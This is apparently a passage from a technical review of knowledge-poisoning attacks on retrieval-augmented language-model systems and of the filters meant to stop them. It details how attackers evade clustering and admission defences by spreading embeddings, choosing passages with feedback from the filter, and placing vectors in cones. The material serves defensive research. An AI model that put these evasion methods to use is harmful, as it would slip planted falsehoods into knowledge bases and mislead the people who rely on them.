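| Poisoned passages added per question | ASR, original texts | ASR, varied texts |
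|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 9% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% |

All the rates for varied texts are low, but they do not show that clustering still worked, because the second stage could have caught texts that clustering missed. Accuracy does not show it either, because it was between 64% and 68%, and the same model answers 70% of NQ questions correctly from memory.

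The first row suggests that the varied texts were less persuasive or harder to retrieve, since variation between passages cannot have an effect when there is only one. With two or more passages, the varied texts did better than the originals. This would make sense if each varied passage was weaker but more of them survived clustering. The differences are only a few points on a small question set, so some may be due to chance.

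In an earlier test with Llama and the original texts, removing the clustering stage raised the ASR to between 28% and 41%. The ASR for the varied texts stayed far below that, so either clustering still removed many of them or the texts were too weak. Testing the clustering stage alone would have shown which.

Rewording only the question inside each passage has no visible effect on clustering. When Jung and colleagues replaced the exact question in PoisonedRAG's passages with a paraphrase, the attack success rate under TrustRAG went from 8.2% to 8.3%. The passages still supported the same false answer and resembled the same question.

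Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender on MS MARCO against an attacker who knew how it worked, with two poisoned passages for every clean one. The attack success rate was 15% when the attacker reduced the cosine similarity between the poisoned passages, 12% with synonyms, 8% with paraphrases and 13% with a mixture of these methods. Without a defence, the reduced-similarity attack succeeded 97% of the time.

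For comparison, the ordinary PoisonedRAG attack at the same ratio on MS MARCO had an ASR between 4% and 10% under RAGDefender, depending on the answering model. Paraphrasing therefore gave the attacker no obvious advantage, while reducing the similarity raised the ASR by at least five points. Kim and colleagues suggest that synonyms fail because the passages must keep certain key terms to stay close in meaning, and RAGDefender counts those terms.

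The main weakness of the similarity test is that the paper does not report how far apart the poisoned passages moved. An attacker could lower their average similarity from 0.976 to 0.7, and they would still be more than twice as similar to each other as the honest passages, which average 0.309. An ASR of 15% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether this gap narrowed slightly or closed.

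### Separate groups

An attacker can split the passages into groups instead of scattering them all. Kim and colleagues planted several groups for each NQ question, each supporting a different false answer. With ten poisoned passages for every clean one, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate from 99% to 18%.

This result suggests that the groups stayed fairly close together. Suppose RAGDefender receives 5 honest passages and 50 poisoned ones, with the poisoned ones in three groups of about equal size. If its two-way clustering separates the honest passages from the poisoned ones, it can correctly estimate that 50 are poisoned. If it instead separates one poisoned group of 17 from the rest, its estimate is at most 55 − 17 = 38, and at least 12 poisoned passages remain. That many would usually mislead the model, so an ASR of 18% implies that the clustering mostly separated the honest passages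 from the poisoned ones.

Passages that give different false answers can still share a topic and a sentence pattern, as the false capitals do in RAGDefender's France example. An attacker who plants several false answers also loses control over which one the model outputs.

Jiao and colleagues tried a similar split against GuardRAG. They divided five poisoned passages into groups of three and two that were meant to differ in meaning. At least three of the five reached the top 10 for every question. GuardRAG still removed 99% of the poisoned passages and cut the ASR from 76% to 6%.

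The removal rate is too high for the split to have worked. GuardRAG deletes only one cluster per question, so if the two groups had formed separate clusters, it could have deleted at most three of the five passages, or 60%. Had this happened for even one question in ten, the overall rate could not have exceeded

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 60% = 96%

leaving aside near-duplicates. The filter must therefore have put all five passages in one cluster for almost every question. The test shows that texts written to differ in meaning can still lie close together in BGE's embeddings, but it does not show how GuardRAG copes with poison that forms two clusters.

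At a GuardRAG threshold of 0.6, two poisoned groups stay separate only if the average distance between members of one and members of the other exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a cosine similarity below about 0.82. Honest passages retrieved for the same HotpotQA question are 0.65 apart on average, so the two groups would have to differ almost as much as honest passages do.

### Selection with feedback from the filter

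An attacker who can run the filter does not have to guess which passages it will group. In a second test by Jiao and colleagues, the attacker wrote 15 candidate passages per question and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose the five that were least concentrated but still easy to retrieve. The results for both tests were:

| Attack | At least three poisoned passages in the top 10 | Poison removed | ASR, no defence | ASR, GuardRAG | Accuracy, GuardRAG |
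|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three and two | 100% | 99% | 76% | 6% | 88% |
| Five chosen from 15 with feedback | 93% | 72% | 77% | 23% | 64% |

When the attacker chose passages this way, at least three still reached the top 10 for 93% of the questions, and the undefended ASR was no lower than with the split. GuardRAG became considerably less effective but still prevented most of the false answers.

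GuardRAG removed an average of 72% of the poisoned passages. It may have missed one or two of the five passages per question, or removed all five for most questions and none for the rest. In the second case, poison would remain for 28% of the questions, and if attacks on those questions succeeded at the undefended rate of 77%, the overall ASR would be about 22%. The measured ASR was 23%, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it.

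Accuracy fell by 24 points compared with the split attack, while the ASR rose by only 17, so some questions probably received neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. One likely reason is that GuardRAG deletes whichever eligible cluster has the highest score. If the poisoned passages no longer form a group of three, that cluster may consist of honest passages, and the filter removes evidence for the correct answer while leaving the poison. The honest removal rate would test this explanation, but the results for this attack do not include it.

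### Passages designed to spread out

In CamoDocs, an attack by Jung and colleagues, each poisoned passage combines the false claim with ordinary text on the subject and leaves out the question. The attacker also changes some words to move the passage's embedding away from those of the other poisoned passages. This step uses a separate encoder, so the attacker does not need access to the system's retriever or language model.

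They planted ten passages per question and tested 1,000 questions from each set. The table gives ASRs for Llama 3.1 8B under three of their seven defences. The question check deletes passages that nearly repeat the question, and isolation forest looks for outliers among the embeddings.

| Question set | Attack | Question check | Isolation forest | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 8% | 62% | 8% |
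| HotpotQA | CamoDocs | 75% | 76% | 29% |
| HotpotQA | CamoDocs with the question added | 8% | 76% | 10% |
| NQ | PoisonedRAG | 7% | 65% | 6% |
| NQ | CamoDocs | 40% | 42% | 9% |
| NQ | CamoDocs with the question added | 7% | 71% | 9% |
| MS MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 12% | 59% | 12% |
| MS MARCO | CamoDocs | 28% | 25% | 16% |
| MS MARCO | CamoDocs with the question added | 12% | 70% | 18% |

Against TrustRAG, CamoDocs had more than three times PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) on HotpotQA, but its ASR was only about three percentage points higher on NQ and MS MARCO. Some of the successes counted there were probably ordinary model errors. The question check should remove nearly every passage that contains the question, yet PoisonedRAG's ASR was still 7% to 12%, which may be close to how often the model gives the attacker's answer without any poison.

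Isolation forest offered little protection, as expected when many poisoned passages lie close together and are not outliers. Screening each passage with a language model also failed on HotpotQA, where CamoDocs reached 71%.

In an ablation on HotpotQA, spreading the embeddings caused most of the gain against TrustRAG. False passages without any of the changes had an ASR of 8.7%. Adding ordinary text and dividing it differently among the passages raised the ASR to 11.5%, and replacing words to spread the embeddings raised it to 28.7%. A final step to make the text more readable brought it to 29.1%. When Jung and colleagues instead replaced the same number of words at random, the ASR was only 16.3%.

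The poisoned passages did not have to move very far apart, because TrustRAG relies on a fixed similarity cut-off, which Zhou and colleagues set at 0.85 and Jung and colleagues at 0.88. In the encoder that TrustRAG used for clustering, the passages' average cosine similarity with each other was about 0.84, compared with 0.90 after random replacement. The attacker only needed to move many of the groups below the cut-off, so the passages could still resemble each other far more than most texts do.

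An operator could lower the cut-off, but TrustRAG already deletes many unpoisoned passages on some collections. On NeoQA, a set of questions about invented news events, it deleted 91% of the retrieved passages when there was no attack, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. No cut-off tested between 0.10 and 0.99 brought accuracy above 13%.

The attack's success also depended heavily on the answering model. On HotpotQA with TrustRAG, CamoDocs succeeded 24% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. With only the question check, the rates were 76% and 72%, so Claude was about as easy to mislead when the poison reached it. The difference under TrustRAG probably came from the second stage, which depends on the model's own knowledge. As in the test of varied texts, these rates do not measure clustering alone.

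The attack also worked with other retrievers. Against TrustRAG on HotpotQA, the ASR was 25% with Qwen3-emb-0.6B and 21% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, compared with 29% with Contriever. A passage that has a very long vector in one encoder rarely has one in another, but an attacker who wants to spread passages out only needs enough of the differences between them to carry over.

### What the attacker gives up

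Spreading passages apart can make them harder to retrieve. The 2c² − 1 bound forces passages together only when they are extremely close to the question, so in theory they can be both spread out and retrievable. But an easy way to get a passage retrieved is to add the question to it, which also makes the passages more alike.

CamoDocs illustrates this conflict. Isolation forest appears to have removed few of its passages, so the ASRs in that column roughly show how strong the attack is when most of the poison gets through. Adding the question raised the ASR from 42% to 71% on NQ and from 25% to 70% on MS MARCO, but made no difference on HotpotQA. The original PoisonedRAG tests showed that false claims are easy to retrieve on HotpotQA even without the question, so an attacker there can leave it out without weakening the attack. This may be why CamoDocs evaded TrustRAG only on HotpotQA.

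Adding the question also undid most of the evasion on HotpotQA, where the ASR under TrustRAG fell from 29% to 10%. But on MS MARCO, the version with the question did slightly better even against TrustRAG. The extra passages that reached the model may have outweighed those that clustering removed.

The changed words also make the text less natural. CamoDocs passages had an average perplexity of about 400 under GPT-2, down from 739 before the step that improves readability. Perplexity tests failed against PoisonedRAG because its passages were fluent, but the tests might work better against text like this. Changing fewer words would make the text more natural but would probably leave the embeddings closer together.

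Evading the filter is also harder without a copy to test against. GuardRAG's formulas and BGE encoder are public, so an outsider could run one. But the threshold depends on every passage retrieved for the question, including the legitimate ones. An attacker could approximate the legitimate passages for a collection based on Wikipedia, but would find this much harder for a company's internal files. Without a good copy of the filter, the attacker would have to plant passages and judge from the system's answers whether the filter had removed them.

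### How thorough the searches were

None of the three design teams reports testing its complete filter against an attacker who rewrites passages step by step to evade it. Zhou and colleagues varied the texts but did not use TrustRAG's decisions to improve them. Kim and colleagues tested an attacker who targets particular signals, such as similarity and key words, but left stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

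The attacker in the GuardRAG feedback test had only 15 passages, which can form 3,003 sets of five. A computer could check every set for a question fairly quickly, but the attacker used beam search, which normally examines only some of them. With 50 passages, there would be more than two million sets to choose from. An attacker could also rewrite the passages that GuardRAG caught and try again. The ASR of 23% therefore comes from a small search, and a stronger attacker might exceed it. The figure is also imprecise, because with 100 questions, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 16% to 32%.

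CamoDocs searched more extensively over words and used a much larger set of questions, but it aimed to spread the embeddings in general and did not use TrustRAG's decisions as feedback. Jung and colleagues' seven defences did not include GuardRAG or RAGDefender.

GuardRAG might catch many CamoDocs passages because it sets a threshold for each question. The CamoDocs passages' average cosine similarity of 0.84 corresponds to a distance of about 0.56. GuardRAG removed 99% of white-box PoisonedRAG passages on HotpotQA, which were 0.49 apart in BGE's embeddings, and 87% of those on MS MARCO, which were 0.52 apart. However, distances from different encoders are only loosely comparable, and an attacker who faced GuardRAG could try to spread the passages further apart.

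## Can geometry alone tell a coordinated attack from an honest upload?

A detector that uses only embedding geometry cannot distinguish a coordinated attack from honest uploads whose embeddings fall in the same places. A simple statistical bound makes this limit precise, and it applies to every algorithm that uses only geometry. How much the bound matters in practice depends on how often honest uploads fall where attacks do. The main study of this limit built such uploads artificially and did not measure how common they are.

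### The total variation bound

Let A be the probability distribution of the embeddings that attacks produce, and H the distribution for honest uploads. The total variation distance between A and H is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any region R of the embedding space:

TV(A, H) = max over R of |A(R) − H(R)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

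A detector that sees only embeddings flags whatever falls in some region R. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks it flags, is A(R), and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of honest uploads it flags, is H(R). Therefore

TPR − FPR = A(R) − H(R) ≤ TV(A, H)

Flagging some embeddings at random doesn't help, because such a detector is an average of detectors that each obey the bound.

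Suppose the space has three regions, and that honest users later begin to upload more documents in the first:

| Region | Attacks | Honest uploads, before | Honest uploads, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Before the change, the distance is 0.5. Flagging region 1 catches 60% of attacks but also flags 10% of honest uploads. Flagging regions 1 and 2 raises those rates to 90% and 40%, so the difference is 50 percentage points in both cases. After the change, the distance is 0.1. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 11% of attacks under the bound, and the best possible detector here would catch 1.2%.

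A detector can also judge several documents together. A and H then describe whole batches and may be further apart. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which applies the bound to detecting AI-written text, cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, where δ is the distance for one sample. At δ = 0.1 that is about 100 documents, far more than most poisoning attacks need. But documents in one attack are not independent, so their arrangement may make the attack detectable with fewer.

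### A gate for new documents

*When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) proposes a gate that checks each document before the system can retrieve it. Like the scanner by Habler and colleagues, the gate looks for hubs. It keeps about 5,570 sample queries, called sentinels, and records how similar each one is to its tenth-best stored document. A new document that beats this similarity would enter that sentinel's top 10, and the gate quarantines any document that would do this for too many sentinels. Pathak and Sharma set the cut-off at 0.07% of the sentinels, or about four, so that the gate would flag 1% of a sample of 5,000 honest documents.

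Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, then attacked their own gate. They placed ten vectors in a narrow cone around one target question, shifted slightly away from the average query if necessary. Each vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the question, compared with about 0.68 for the tenth-best honest document, so the vectors rank at the top for the target but enter few sentinels' results. In a collection of 100,000 documents, they took an average of 9.96 of the top 10 places, and the gate admitted all ten in 99% of cases.

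The attack also worked when written as ordinary text. Each document contained the question's wording and a planted claim, and the gate admitted all ten documents. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, repeated the claim for 88% of the target questions.

Pathak and Sharma next added two tests on batches of new documents. One measures how similar each document is to the closest others in its batch, and the other counts how often documents in the batch would appear for the same sentinels. They set the cut-offs to flag 1% of bulk uploads of real documents on one topic. The attacker responded by widening the cone. If δ now stands for its width, each vector has a cosine of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the centre, and two vectors have a cosine of about 1/(1 + δ²) with each other:

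| Cone width (δ) | Cosine with the centre | Cosine between vectors | Top-10 places held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 4.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 4.6 |
| 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

Attack vectors in a narrow cone fail the similarity test, and in a very wide cone some of them no longer reach the top 10. At widths in between, the attack keeps nearly half of the top-10 places. At a width of 0.55, the attack vectors are about as similar to each other as the honest passages that Jiao and colleagues retrieved for one Natural Questions query.

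Over five runs, the best width held an average of 4.5 places. Loosening the cut-offs to flag up to 10% of honest uploads did not reduce this. On a second collection of general web text, the attack held 7.8 places. Pathak and Sharma also rebuilt the defences for five encoders:

| Encoder | Single poisoned documents the gate admits | Top-10 places held under the combined defences |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 61% | 8.3 |
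| BGE-base | 74% | 8.7 |
| BGE-large | 69% | 8.8 |
| GTE-large | 78% | 7.6 |
| E5-large | 9% | 9.3 |

With E5-large, the gate stopped most single documents, but the coordinated attack also did better with it than with any other encoder. The main test also used BGE-large, where the attack held 4.5 places instead of 8.8. The sweep used newly chosen sentinels and cut-offs, so the exact figures depend heavily on calibration.

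### What Proposition 1 adds

Proposition 1 in the paper extends the result from these tests to every defence of the same kind. It applies the total variation bound to whole batches:

recall − FPR ≤ TV(A_δ, H)

Recall is the true-positive rate. A_δ is the distribution of attack batches at cone width δ, and H is the distribution of honest batches on one topic. The attacker can choose the δ that minimizes the distance between A_δ and H.

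The proposition assumes that the defence receives only the embeddings in the batch and the sentinels, and that attack and honest batches are the same size. The decision must also be a measurable function of those inputs, as it is for any practical algorithm. The underlying bound would still hold if the defence also used the stored collection as a reference. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents, explains that the bound covers everything a monitor receives, including reference records.

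The proposition does not prove that the distance is small, so Pathak and Sharma checked with a two-sample test, in which a classifier learns to tell two kinds of data apart. They trained a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on thousands of attack and honest batches. Its inputs included the similarities within each batch, the batch's shape and its position relative to the sentinels.

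The classifier perfectly separated attacks from real documents in their natural places, with an AUC of 1.00 (guessing gives 0.5). This held even for niche topics that the sentinels covered poorly. Pathak and Sharma then made a location-matched comparison group by taking real, closely related documents and placing their embeddings in directions where an attack could pass the gate. Against these, the AUC was 0.46, no better than chance. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of an honest stream that included matched uploads, the classifier caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of the matched uploads.

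An ablation showed that the perfect score came from position relative to the sentinels. The group's shape did not distinguish an attack from an honest batch of the same shape.

Pathak and Sharma go too far when they conclude from the chance result that the distance is near zero. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) explains that any one classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance. Another classifier might find a difference that this one missed, especially since this one was given only summaries of each batch, not the full embeddings.

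The matched uploads are also artificial because they pair real text with positions the encoder did not give it. An honest document would land there naturally only if it resembled a user's question about as closely as the attack does. A page of frequently asked questions might, but questions and passages often occupy different regions of the embedding space, which the surrogate attack on vector databases exploited. The test therefore shows what would happen if honest users uploaded documents that landed in those positions.

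The tables show attacks still holding places in the retrieval results despite the combined defences, but much of this may reflect the weakness of the two batch tests rather than a general limit of geometry. Those tests had to let through real uploads on one topic, whereas the classifier separated attacks from such uploads perfectly.

### Why the comparison group matters

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on which honest documents it faces. Suppose that a share w of honest uploads looks exactly like attacks and that a detector can recognise everything else as honest. If it flags a fraction r of attacks, it also flags a fraction r of the lookalikes, so its overall false-positive rate is w × r. At an FPR of 1%, the largest share of attacks it can catch is 0.01/w, up to a maximum of 100%:

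| Share of honest uploads that look like attacks (w) | Most attacks a detector can catch at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 100% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 26% | 4% |
| 100% | 1% |

Pathak and Sharma do not state what share of their honest stream consists of matched uploads. If all the false alarms came from matched uploads, an FPR of 1% overall and 3.8% among matched uploads implies a share of about 26%. That seems high for a general encyclopedia, though perhaps not for a company adding documents on a new product. An operator would need to measure the share in their own stream before deciding whether an admission filter is worthwhile.

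A detector with a low average false positive rate (FPR) can also harm a few people severely. If 1% of honest uploads look like attacks, a detector can catch every attack at an FPR of 1%, but only by quarantining all of those uploads. The original gate similarly flagged 1.2% of random documents but 86% of the 1,000 honest documents that appeared most often in search results. Those 1,000 made up 1% of the collection, so they probably accounted for about 70% of all false alarms.

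Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, used a more demanding comparison group, pairs of honest passages on the same topic. Their attack plants six differently worded passages that support one false answer. A filter based on cosine similarity in the E5 encoder gave these results:

| Cosine cut-off | Poisoned groups flagged | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
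|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle row compares groups with pairs, so it probably looks like a better compromise than it is. Six passages form 15 pairs. If one similar pair is enough to flag a group, and the pairs are independent, the filter would flag about 24% of honest groups of six at a cut-off of 0.95 and about 86% at 0.90. Real pairs within a group are not independent, so these figures are rough, but the false-positive rate for groups is probably well above 1.8%.

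Near-duplicate checks can even flag honest documents while missing every planted one. In *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), six of the 1,478 human-written documents had a near-duplicate (cosine similarity above 0.95), while none of the 588 planted documents did.

### Can a filter on retrieved passages escape?

Proposition 1 covers documents that are screened on arrival, before anyone has asked the target question. A filter on retrieved passages can also use the question and any older passages that rank beside the new ones. The total variation bound still applies, but it now depends on the distance between poisoned and honest retrieved sets, and that distance could be larger.

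Knowing the question is not enough to make an attack easier to tell from an honest upload. If an honest specialist upload has the same embeddings as an attack would, it also fills the top 10 results for that question, and the two sets look the same. A filter can work only if honest passages for the question are usually arranged differently from poisoned ones. Quan and colleagues assume that most retrieved passages are honest, which is false when an attack takes all ten places. Gao and colleagues expect honest documents to be scattered because their origins and subjects vary. A batch from one specialist source breaks that assumption, as did the honest paraphrases that GuardRAG deleted.

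Measurements of CoordGuard, which does use the question, suggest that retrieved sets carry some signal. Li and colleagues found AUCs between 0.66 and 0.74 across seven encoders. When they set the filter to act on about 10% of clean queries, it acted on 51% of attacked ones. The bound implies that the distance between attacked and clean sets in that test was at least about 0.41.

The attacker can reduce this margin just by selecting among finished passages. With a stricter setting that should affect about 5% of clean queries, CoordGuard acted on 33% of attacked queries. After the attacker chose passages to lower CoordGuard's score, that share fell to 13%, and the margin fell from about 28 points to 8.

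CoordGuard barely distinguishes poisoned queries from clean ones when it deletes every group it finds. It deleted a group for 92% of poisoned queries and 90% of clean ones, and accuracy on clean Natural Questions queries fell from 33% to 19%. In 80% of the cases where accuracy fell, the deleted group held the only passages that supported the answer.

### Source, time and demand

Proposition 1 does not limit defences that use a document's source, author or upload time, or the queries that retrieve it. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that looks for a recent group of documents retrieved by very few different queries. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 honest new uploads, it caught every attack at a false positive rate of 1%.

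Pathak and Sharma contrast this with the 4.2% that their admission classifier caught, but the comparison may be uneven. They describe the honest uploads in the new test as covering topics that many users ask about, and do not say that these uploads matched the attacks' locations. The detector correctly did not flag 714 queries that retrieved honest new uploads, an average of only about 2.4 per upload, so a specialist document that answers one rare question could still look like an attack. They expect attackers to evade the detector by targeting popular questions, waiting until their documents are no longer recent, or sending fake queries.

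Checks on the source can separate documents with identical embeddings, but they need a reliable record of which sources are trustworthy. Pathak and Sharma calculated that rejecting every document from an untrusted source keeps the false positive rate at 1% only if at least 99% of honest sources are already on the trusted list. *RAGShield* (2026), a defence for government document systems, blocks documents without a valid cryptographic signature, which stops outsiders but not an insider who can sign. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a filter that admitted only listed documents could not tell a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment to the rules. According to *VectorSmuggle* (2026), major vector databases do not appear to verify the origin of stored embeddings by default, so operators may have to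 build such checks themselves.

Knowing a document's source can also improve a geometric test. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured each new document's distance to its ten nearest neighbours from other sources, so that an attacker's own documents would not count as neighbours. They combined this distance with a test for repetition within the document. The detector caught 125 of 128 poisoned documents of the type used to develop it, but only 4 of 64 that hid the poison with natural-sounding text, and it wrongly rejected 65 of 320 honest documents.
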